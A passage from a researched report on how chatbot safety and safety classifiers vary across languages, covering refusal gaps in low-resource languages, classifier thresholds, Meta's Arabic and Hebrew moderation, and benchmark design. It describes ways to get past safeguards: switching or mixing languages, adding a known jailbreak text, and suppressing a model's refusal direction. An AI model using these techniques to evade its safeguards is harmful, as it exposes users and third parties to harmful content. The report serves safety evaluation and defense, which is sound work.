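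### What has changed since

More recent tests show smaller gaps in many languages. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers in every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Human annotators judged the answers, but most languages had only a few annotators.

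They also noticed that in Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay, Cantonese and Mandarin, the models sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. A classifier that checks replies would have to recognize the harm despite the warning.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, also reported minimal differences between languages in safety tests of its Mythos Preview model. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of those tests, 97.8% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless. The comparison covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so the result doesn't apply to low-resource languages.

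Three smaller open chatbots from 2024 did not show this improvement in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent them 572 harmful requests in 14 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*.

| Chatbot | Complied in English | Complied in Yoruba | Highest rate in the other 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 82.9% | 29.2% (Korean) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 74.0% | 23.4% (Korean) |
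| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 56.6% | 7.9% (Korean) |

Without Yoruba in the test, these chatbots' safeguards would have looked far more even across languages. Newer models understand Yoruba much better. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores on general questions of up to 98.5% in Yoruba and up to 99.5% in German. But those scores measure understanding, and a chatbot that understands a harmful request may still comply with it.

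### Separating the causes of failure

A chatbot may answer a harmful prompt unsafely because the chatbot is unsafe in general, because the language is difficult for every chatbot, or because that particular prompt changed in translation. A raw failure rate cannot separate these causes. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate them using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together, based on who answered what correctly. Here the students are chatbots, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one.

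The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its grades matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

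The team modeled the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- **θ**, the chatbot's general safety.
- **δ**, an adjustment for how that chatbot does in a given language.
- **β**, the hardness of the prompt, meaning how difficult it is for chatbots to answer it safely in English.
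- **γ**, the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- **τ**, the prompt-specific gap, which is any extra difficulty of one prompt in one language.
- **α**, how sharply a prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If a hypothetical chatbot has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If in Swahili the chatbot's adjustment is −0.2, the language adds 0.3 and the prompt-specific gap is 0.5, the probability falls to σ(2 − 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.5) = σ(1), or 73%.

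The difficulty of a language and the gaps of its individual prompts are hard to tell apart, since both lower the chance of a safe answer. To separate them, the team chose the 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages, held their gaps close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps are small. In simulations designed to resemble the real data, 3% to 27% of the chosen anchors actually had a gap, depending on how common gaps were.

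General safety and prompt hardness explain much of the results without information about the language. When the team withheld all the results for one language, the model still predicted them well, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some prompt-specific gaps were still substantial. Among the 275 non-anchor prompts, 44% had a notable gap in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

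### Chatbots that fail most in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude, the chatbot gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language. The count of models is more informative, since one model can account for four configurations. At a single setting, 6 of the 16 models gave the most unsafe answers in English.

The pattern is clearest in Grok, where 22.0% of answers across its configurations were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so the differences between its languages probably matter less in practice. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies.

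Grok gave unsafe answers less often in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali than in English, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded answers that suggested it hadn't understood the prompt. Another model flagged 4.0% of answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali for this reason. Excluding them raised the unsafe rates to 16.1%, 15.0% and 12.5%, compared with 22.3% for English.

The check covered only Grok, and it counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a chatbot that recognized one alarming word and refused would have passed. In other studies, a model's poor grasp of the language can badly distort the results. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, describes a base model that looked safe before any safety training because it couldn't write fluent Hausa.

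Another possible explanation is that prompts written in English work best in English. To test this, the team repeated the experiment with XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Zhang and colleagues describe both test sets as English-authored, but Wang, Tu and colleagues took 13 of XSafety's 14 categories from a Chinese dataset. The XSafety result is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots can fail most in English for reasons other than the prompts' original language.

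However, the configurations that did worst in English differed somewhat between MultiJail and XSafety. Eight from the GPT family did worst in English only on XSafety, and eight from the Grok family did so only on MultiJail. An operator therefore can't assume that a chatbot family has a fixed weakest language, because it depends partly on the prompts.

### Inconsistent answers and faulty translations

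Answers in low-resource languages were less consistent. Over the ten attempts, more prompts in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili received a mixture of safe and unsafe answers than in English, which had the fewest. Testing each prompt only once can therefore mislead. If a chatbot answers a request unsafely one time in five, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, but someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A classifier that checks prompts will normally give the same verdict on the same text, so it would stop either all ten attempts or none.

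Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, partly because most of the translations were good. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems.

The few serious translation errors had large effects. The native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme gaps, where about two would be expected by chance. In Bengali, for example, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about heating it. Chatbots answered the altered prompt more readily, and the study counted this as a safety gap.

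The hot-wiring prompt accounts for 7 of the 15 largest gaps, each in a different language. Zhang and colleagues found that theft had the largest average gap of any category, and they suggest that physical harms transfer less well between languages than abstract ones. The theft average depends heavily on this one prompt, so it is weak evidence for that idea.

Well-translated prompts could have large gaps too. Of 30 with extreme gaps, native speakers thought 12 contained an unfamiliar concept or sounded more or less threatening in translation. One asked for someone's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Nobody has yet rated the Swahili and Javanese translations this way, although those languages had the most prompts with notable gaps.

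### Does refusal transfer between languages?

The Stanford researchers studied finished answers, but others have looked inside chatbots for signs that safety training in English carries over to other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then rewrote them to fit local culture and usage.

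For each model, the team averaged its internal activity on harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a list of numbers, r_en, called the refusal direction. They calculated the same difference, r_l, in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_l) / (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% would mean that the English signal is fully present, and 0% that none of it is. A negative share means that harmful prompts shift the model's activity the opposite way. The shares for the corrected translations were:

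| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept a sizable part of the signal. The culturally adapted prompts gave results within about 3 points of these, so language mattered much more than local phrasing on this measure. The models had only about a 1% chance of starting with a standard refusal, though that figure misses unusual refusals and may be lower because the models often wrote garbled text. The Amharic results are especially uncertain because the models split Amharic words into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted.

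Wang, Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they suppressed the English refusal direction in chatbots, refusals also fell sharply in the other languages that had reliable safeguards. Suppressing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. Even in Yoruba, suppressing the English direction raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful requests from 57% to 87%, so the shared mechanism had been blocking some of them.

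These results are compatible if a chatbot has one refusal mechanism that requests in some languages rarely trigger. The two teams' choice of prompts supports this reading. Before calculating a refusal direction, Wang, Wang and colleagues removed harmful prompts that the chatbot showed little tendency to refuse. Oppong and colleagues didn't filter theirs this way, so their results also include cases where refusal doesn't happen. Most of the 14 languages in the earlier study are well resourced, so its findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

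The Stanford and African studies tested different sets of languages and models. The African study did not include Bengali or Javanese, and the commercial chatbots may have had safety training in more languages than the open models. Both studies tested Swahili, but Oppong and colleagues found that even the Swahili result depended on the model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that chatbots separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. On a measure of how distinct the two groups are, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 to 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba. This matters for classifiers built on such models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, although training the model as a classifier may improve the separation. In the Hausa study, models trained on Hausa safety examples seemed to learn to tell safe from unsafe more easily than they learned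 the language skills to respond well. That is somewhat encouraging for classifiers, because their main task is to tell safe from unsafe.

### When the chatbot and the classifier both fail

The failure rates of a chatbot and its classifier multiply, as they do for two classifiers in series. Suppose that in one language a chatbot fails on 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10% of those, so 0.5% of harmful requests get through. If the chatbot fails on 20% in another language and the classifier misses 40% of those, 8% get through. That is 16 times as many, although each layer's failure rate is only four times as high.

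The classifier's miss rate in this calculation applies only to requests that the chatbot fails to refuse. Developers usually measure the rate on all harmful requests, which can give a different figure. Suppose that, of 1,000 harmful requests in the second language, the chatbot fails to refuse 200 and the classifier misses 400. If the errors are unrelated, the classifier misses 40% of the 200, and 80 get through. If both layers tend to fail on the same slang, the classifier might miss 70% of the 200, and 140 would get through. In the worst case, all 200 would get through.

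The two layers may share a base model, have learned from the same translated examples, or lack the same local knowledge. If so, the second layer helps least with the requests that the first one misses.

A small classifier could reverse Grok's advantage in Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 12.3%, against 22.0% in English. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 2% of harmful requests in English and 39% in Bengali. If Grok's errors and the classifier's were unrelated, the two together would let through about 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 4.8% in Bengali. With the 8-billion-parameter version, which missed 9% in Bengali, the Bengali figure would fall to 1.1%. This is only a rough illustration, because the rates come from different sets of prompts.

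### Attackers and ordinary speakers

Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages other than English, measuring the risk both to someone who speaks only one of them, such as Javanese, and from an attacker who can try all nine. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of prompts on average across the languages, but an attacker who tried all nine would get at least one unsafe answer for 27.3% of prompts. Adding a known English jailbreak text raised these rates to 40.7% and 79.0%. With that text, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 28.3% even in English, and it differed little between languages with more data and those with less.

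The weakest language matters most for security against attackers, even if few customers use it. An operator could block messages in that language, but this would also shut out its speakers. The relevant figure for them is the failure rate in their own language, which an average or a best-of-nine result can hide.

Ordinary speakers can also be harmed without asking for anything harmful. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a chatbot that, when responding in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A classifier that checked only the user's question would have had nothing to flag. The review also cites an experiment in which mixing languages within a prompt got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time, and notes that many people in Africa mix languages in everyday speech. A classifier that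 treated mixing as a sign of an attack would block their ordinary messages.

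## Do speakers face missed harm, false alarms or both?

Speakers of poorly served languages face both missed harm and false alarms. The classifier and its threshold determine which is more common. In some languages, a classifier both misses more harm and blocks more harmless messages than in English.

### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

A single setting can change Qwen3Guard's verdict, because strict mode counts content labeled "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. To build this label, the Qwen Team split their training data into two halves. They trained a strict model and a permissive model on the first half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Both models then labeled the second half, and the examples they disagreed on became "controversial". The team repeated the process with the halves swapped and used a larger model to clean up the labels. The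 finished classifier learned to apply the "controversial" label itself.

The table shows F1 scores from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* for the 8-billion-parameter version on the toxic prompts of RTP-LX. The last two columns are estimated by treating every prompt as harmful, as before.

| Language | F1, strict | F1, loose | Misses per 100, strict | Misses per 100, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 | 15 | 40 |
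| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 | 20 | 37 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 | 16 | 63 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 | 21 | 72 |
| Average of 30 others | 83.9 | 43.9 | 28 | 72 |

In strict mode, the classifier protects Japanese speakers almost as well as English speakers. In loose mode, it misses 63% of harmful prompts in Japanese and 40% in English, because it labels many more of the Japanese prompts "controversial".

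For the thirty other languages, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the score by 40 points, while going from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters in strict mode lowers it by 12. The smallest version scores 72.2 in strict mode, far above the largest version in loose mode. An operator worried about missed harm should therefore check the mode before paying for a larger model.

Part of the fall in score comes from how RTP-LX defines harm. It counts insults and microaggressions as harmful, but an operator might reasonably allow many of them, so loose mode loses points for following a more permissive policy. Most of the prompts are versions of the same English originals, though, so this difference in policy should affect all languages about equally. It can't easily explain why the score falls so much further in Japanese and Arabic than in English.

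Strict mode can raise more false alarms. It flags everything that loose mode flags and more, so its recall can't be lower, and any drop in F1 must come from the extra false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of English prompts with more permissive labels, the same model's F1 is 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On a Chinese translation of ToxicChat, its F1 is 78.7 in loose mode and 68.0 in strict mode. On the chatbot replies in the PolyGuard benchmark, the two modes score within a point of each other, both in English and in the average for the eight languages without their own column in the results table.

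### Both errors in Southeast Asia

The best evidence on false alarms by language comes from *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a three-part benchmark covering English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

- **General** has 600 prompts with replies per language, drawn from English safety datasets. Annotators fluent in both languages corrected machine translations and could make the wording ruder or more natural.
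- **In the wild** has safe and unsafe prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, such as festivals and public figures, each with an English version.
- **Content generation** has requests for text encouraging things that people in a given country are not supposed to do. Four annotators labeled each item, and those without a clear majority became "sensitive".

The same team later published F1 scores and false-positive rates for many guards in *SEA-Guard*, which also introduced their own guard, trained on synthetic examples about the region. The two figures together imply recall. If H is the number of harmful items, W the number of harmless ones wrongly flagged and F the F1 score as a fraction, the number caught is

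C = F × (W + H) / (2 − F)

The published false-positive rates fit a total of 349 harmless replies in the General part, which leaves 251 harmful ones. These are the averages across the eight languages for replies, with recall estimated this way:

| Guard model | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 31.6 | 1.8% | 19% |
| Google Model Armor | 41.9 | 9.7% | 30% |
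| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.7 | 7.2% | 63% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 80.1 | 24.5% | 90% |
| SEA-Guard 4B | 79.5 | 24.4% | 88% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 79.8 | 26.5% | 91% |

Google Model Armor, a commercial filtering service, blocks few harmless replies but lets about 70% of harmful ones through. SEA-Guard catches about 90% of harmful replies but blocks a quarter of harmless ones, and its 8-billion-parameter version blocks 28.6%. Neither would suit a general-purpose chatbot without adjustment. Llama Guard 3 catches twice as many harmful replies as Model Armor and blocks fewer harmless ones, so catching more harm doesn't always mean raising more false alarms.

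Burmese shows the widest range of failures. The next table covers prompts in the General part, which has about 251 harmless and 349 harmful prompts per language, as inferred from the rates. The "Caught" figures are again estimates.

| Guard model | English: caught | English: wrongly flagged | Burmese: caught | Burmese: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 54% | 5.2% | 0% | 0.0% |
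| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73% | 12.4% | 10% | 2.4% |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 90% | 32.7% | 13% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57% | 13.5% | 21% | 8.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79% | 12.0% | 57% | 10.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70% | 9.2% | 65% | 36.3% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 93% | 33.9% | 77% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89% | 20.7% | 76% | 21.5% |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 96% | 29.9% | 85% | 29.5% |

In Burmese, OpenAI's moderation service flagged nothing, so it raised no false alarms but missed every harmful prompt. PolyGuard 7B flagged half of the harmless prompts. Its F1 was 72.1, but flagging every prompt would score about 74 because most of the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard 4 missed more harmful prompts and wrongly flagged more harmless ones in Burmese than in English. In Tamil, it wrongly flagged 45.4% of harmless prompts, more than in Burmese, but caught slightly more of the harmful ones than in English.

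The two smallest guards in the table flag little content in Burmese. Llama Guard 3's recall is 63 points lower in Burmese than in English at 1 billion parameters, and 22 points lower at 8 billion. The difference between the two sizes is even larger than in Bengali, which has more data than Burmese.

Other small classifiers raise more false alarms outside English instead of missing more harm. The 0.8-billion-parameter version of *HaloGuard 1.0* misses 9.5% of harmful items in English and fewer in every other language group, but its false-positive rate is higher in all of those groups than in English. Its developers attribute the false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to too few safety examples in those languages. The 4-billion-parameter version has elevated rates of both errors in the Southeast Asian group. A classifier's small size therefore doesn't determine which error speakers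 will face.

### How ambiguous labels turn one error into the other

Some of these error rates depend on how researchers treat disputed items. For example, annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family is safe. Existing guards have no "sensitive" label, so Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive replies as harmful. They counted the prompts as safe because the chatbot can still answer them with care.

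That choice makes the same guard look too strict on prompts and too lenient on replies. On the English items in the content generation part, Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flags 35.9% of "safe" prompts, while on replies it wrongly flags 2.4% and has an F1 of 38.1. The opposite choice would have turned many of the false alarms into correct flags. Results from this part are therefore weaker evidence about missed harm or false alarms than results from the other two parts.

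Labels for hate speech raise the same problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested guards on implicit hate and on harmless sentences chosen for contrast. In French, annotators labeled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences as hateful, so a guard's apparent false alarms on those sentences may match French speakers' judgments.

### Why one threshold gives different errors

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often messages are harmful, so that about 70% of the messages it scores at 70% are harmful. It can be well calibrated in English but badly calibrated in Burmese. When it can't interpret a message, it detects little evidence either way, so its score stays close to a default learned in training. The classifier then flags almost nothing if that default is below the threshold, or almost everything if it is above.

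Suppose a classifier adds up the evidence in each message and flags any total above zero, the point at which the chance of harm is 50%. In English, harmful messages average +2 and harmless ones −2, and each group's totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In a language the classifier knows poorly, the averages are only 1 point apart, and where they fall depends on the classifier's default.

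| Case | Average for harmful / harmless | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2 / −2 | 98% | 2% |
| Poorly known language, low default | −0.5 / −1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Poorly known language, high default | +1.5 / +0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| Poorly known language, threshold halfway between the averages | – | 69% | 31% |

The low default threshold causes more false alarms and the high one causes more missed harm, although the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages equally well in both cases. Giving the language its own threshold balances these errors but can't bring performance up to the English level, because the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap too much.

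The Burmese results include a similar pair. *SEA-Guard* also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 58, because about 58% of these prompts are harmful. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 4 both score 75.4 in Burmese. Yet at their usual settings, ShieldGemma misses about 79% of harmful prompts, while Llama Guard 4 misses 35% and blocks more than a third of harmless ones. Most of this difference probably comes from where each model's scores fall relative to the threshold, though the two curves may also have different shapes.

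No threshold would make the flags from OpenAI's service useful in Burmese, because its score of 58.3 is no better than guessing. The same is true of PolyGuard 0.5B, which scores 56.7. Llama Guard 3 1B scores 71.9, so it has some ability to detect harm in Burmese, and a different threshold would make better use of it.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* found that, across eleven languages, those with more missed harm tended to have fewer false alarms. The rank correlation was −0.73 for a learned classifier at a fixed threshold and −0.91 for a word list. The word list's errors depend on how many of a language's words it contains, while the classifier's depend on its calibration in that language.

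Tasawong and colleagues argue that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice even before languages are compared. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1. That threshold is unsuitable for a product, because harmful items are far more common in the benchmark than in ordinary traffic, so the benchmark F1 understates the effect of false alarms. They also found that guards scored sensitive items as clearly safe or clearly harmful and rarely in between, so an operator who sent uncertain cases to a human reviewer would miss many of these items.

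Choosing a threshold for each language requires labeled examples of harmful and harmless messages in that language. A few hundred may be enough for a rough setting, far fewer than are needed for training, but many low-resource languages don't have even that many.

### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

Meta made opposite moderation errors in two languages when it had a working classifier for only one of them. BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, reported this in September 2022 in a human rights review that Meta commissioned after violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The case is relevant even though it concerns posts on social media, not chatbots, and Arabic, one of the two languages, is not a low-resource language.

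BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators shortly before the crisis. The classifiers were only part of the cause. Meta's rules on dangerous organizations follow US terrorism lists, which affect Palestinians more because Hamas governs Gaza. BSR also found both kinds of error in Arabic and Hebrew, and it had no data on how much content in each language broke the rules.

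BSR judged that the Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which is less common in the training data. The human reviewers who labeled that data didn't always understand the dialect, so the classifiers would have learned their mistakes.

Meta (2023) reported that it had launched a Hebrew classifier and marked the recommendation to do so complete. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Intercept (2023), the company acknowledged internally the next month that it hadn't been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly. A company can count a language as covered even when it isn't using the classifier everywhere people post.

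Meta also changed its thresholds after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that it had been acting on comments with an estimated 80% risk of breaking the rules. It lowered this to 40% in the region, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories when hostile comments kept coming from there. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) describes objections from Muslim employees. Meta said it set the lower threshold because more comments from the territories broke its rules.

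Three in four comments scored at exactly 25% would be harmless if the scores were well calibrated. BSR suspected that the scores were less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, in which case nobody outside Meta can say what the harmless share was. Meta described the change as temporary, but it had not restored the earlier thresholds by 11 December, according to an Oversight Board decision reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law.

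Outside groups continued to report both errors. In an October 2024 letter, published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve organizations complained of too much moderation of content about Palestine and too little of hostile speech in Hebrew. The complaint about Hebrew is difficult to check. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* summarizes a press report that internal documents contained no measure of precision for enforcement in Hebrew, although Meta replied that it had several ways of measuring accuracy in that language.

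In November 2024, Meta launched a system that identifies a post's Arabic dialect and sends the post to a moderator likely to understand it. Meta chose this over building a separate classifier for each dialect. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented and said it expected the new system to reduce errors. It gave no error rates by dialect, so readers can't tell whether Palestinian users now lose fewer harmless posts.

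### What each error costs the speaker

Harmful content that a classifier misses can hurt people who never use the product. BSR linked Meta's failures to remove content to incitement and threats to physical safety, and its wrongful removals to lost freedom of expression and assembly. With a chatbot, the first person harmed by missed content is often the user, such as someone who receives instructions for self-harm.

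A false alarm does more harm when penalties follow it. On Meta's platforms, wrongful removals led to "strikes", which could make an account harder to find or its posts less visible. The strikes stayed in place if the user didn't appeal. Journalists and activists lost reach when they needed it most. During the war in 2023, Meta withheld strikes for some automatic removals, which reduced the harm from false alarms without letting more content through.

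False alarms may leave chatbot users without an answer. On the prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 18.6% of harmless questions in Burmese and 1.0% of the English versions. At those rates, if the errors were independent, someone who asked 20 such questions would have a 98% chance of at least one block in Burmese and an 18% chance in English. A bilingual user can ask again in English, but someone who speaks only Burmese has to reword the question without knowing why it was blocked.

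Operators are also more likely to hear about false alarms than misses, because a blocked user knows something went wrong, while someone who gets a harmful answer may not recognize it as harmful. Meta had no specific measure of the violating content it failed to remove, because that is hard to measure conclusively. An operator that relies on complaints could therefore raise the blocking threshold in a language until the complaints stop, without learning how much harmful content now gets through.

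## How should protection across languages be measured?

Complaints reveal false alarms better than misses, so an operator needs a test to measure both. Native speakers should check the test items, and the test should have enough items to tell a real gap from chance. Few published benchmarks meet both conditions for low-resource languages.

### What existing benchmarks cover

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks published since 2019 and scores each from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions. Twenty-seven of the benchmarks test safety. The other ten test general language skills and are included to compare how the two fields collect data.

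| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average of the 27 safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Native data | Text mostly written or collected in the language | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic variation as a core part of the test | 0.44 |
| Scarce data | A method for dealing with the scarcity | 1.33 |
| Cultural adaptation | Design for the local culture from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
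| Community validation | Participation throughout | 0.78 |
| Results by language | A full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 |
| Over-refusal | A measured error rate on harmless items | 0.93 |
| Operational use | Use in a live product | 0.78 |

Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks do not cover dialects or code-switching. Seven do not measure false alarms at all, and only five measure them systematically. One of those five tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions in mixed languages. A benchmark with only harmful prompts would have given it an excellent score.

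Seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ones. Researchers can evidently collect data in these languages but have seldom done so for safety. Central Asian languages, Indigenous languages of the Americas and many languages of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. Voice messages and images are also rare, since 34 of the 37 benchmarks contain only text.

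Many benchmarks also take their categories of harm from Western policies and so leave out local harms. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark in the review, adds seven categories that the MLCommons and Llama Guard lists lack, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Local categories need scrutiny too, because a government and a minority may disagree about whether talk of separatism is harmful.

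The scores are approximate. One author scored all 37 benchmarks, and the other rescored 12 of them. Their scores matched only 51% of the time, but were within one point of each other 92% of the time. They agreed least on operational use, native data and dialect, and then tightened those definitions. The finding that whole regions are absent doesn't depend on these scores.

### How translation biases a test

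Developers most often fill multilingual benchmarks by translating English items, usually alongside some native or synthetic text. Translation can make a classifier look worse than it is. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Localization* that most standard translation models either tone down toxic text or mistranslate regional slang. ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content for the SafetyBench benchmark and sometimes altered the unsafe answers it did translate. If translation turns a threat into a mild complaint but the item keeps its "harmful" label, a classifier that correctly passes it is scored as having missed harmful content. Similarly, the MultiJail question about hot-wiring a car became one about heating a car.

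Such errors can be common. LinguaSafe, another benchmark in the review, reports errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model rewrote the translations and people corrected them, these rates fell to 12% and 3%. If the remaining errors affected harmful items at the same rates and made every affected item harmless, a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of 88% in Bengali and 97% in Malay. The translation errors would account for the entire 9-point gap.

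Testing on translated text can also make a classifier look better than it is. Translated text tends to keep English word order and turns of phrase, which may suit a model trained on similar text, such as PolyGuard, whose training data is 77% machine-translated. Messages that speakers write themselves contain slang, dialect and informal spelling. On IndoSafety, chatbots that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

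A benchmark translated from English covers only the harms in the English original. If a slur for a neighboring ethnic group has no English equivalent, the benchmark won't include it and can't show whether a classifier detects it. AfriHate, a hate speech collection in 15 African languages, used keywords specific to each culture to find such material.

A small gap between languages on a translated benchmark may mean that the classifier works well, or that easy wording in the translations raised its score about as much as faulty labels lowered it.

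### Translated, adapted and native items

Each kind of item answers a different question.

| Items | What they test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | Whether the classifier does worse when only the language changes | Unnatural wording, translation errors and no local harms |
| Adapted | Whether it still works with local names, references and phrasing | Higher cost, and mostly English ideas of harm |
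| Natively written | Whether it recognizes what speakers actually write | Possible differences in difficulty between languages |

Adaptation requires skilled people. The RTP-LX team paid its professionals between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour.

When test items are written natively in each language, differences in difficulty can badly distort comparisons. In HASOC, a competition on detecting hate speech, the best system had an F1 of 85 in Bodo, a language of northeastern India with very little data, and 81 in English. The organizers attribute this partly to the datasets. Annotators agreed much more often on the Bodo items, which were also the easiest on average, so the scores are not evidence that hate speech detection works better in Bodo.

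One remedy is to translate native items into English. SEA-SafeguardBench does this for its prompts on local topics. Both languages then have the same content, and any damage from translation affects the English version rather than the version in the language that has fewer other tests.

Chua and colleagues combined several methods to build RabakBench, which covers four languages of Singapore. Its 1,341 original items are in Singlish, an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Most come from local web forums, some of them reworded as requests to a chatbot. The other 293 are prompts that language models wrote to make one of five existing guards err, and that a human reviewer judged to fit local usage.

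A benchmark translated from American English would probably miss some local expressions. For example, Singaporeans talk about jumping onto the metro track to express frustration, and most safety classifiers flag this as self-harm.

Only the Singlish part is native. GPT-4o mini translated it into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that language professionals had selected or written. The Tamil scores therefore measure how well guards handle translated Singlish, which may differ from what Tamil speakers in Singapore write. These are some of the F1 scores:

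| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
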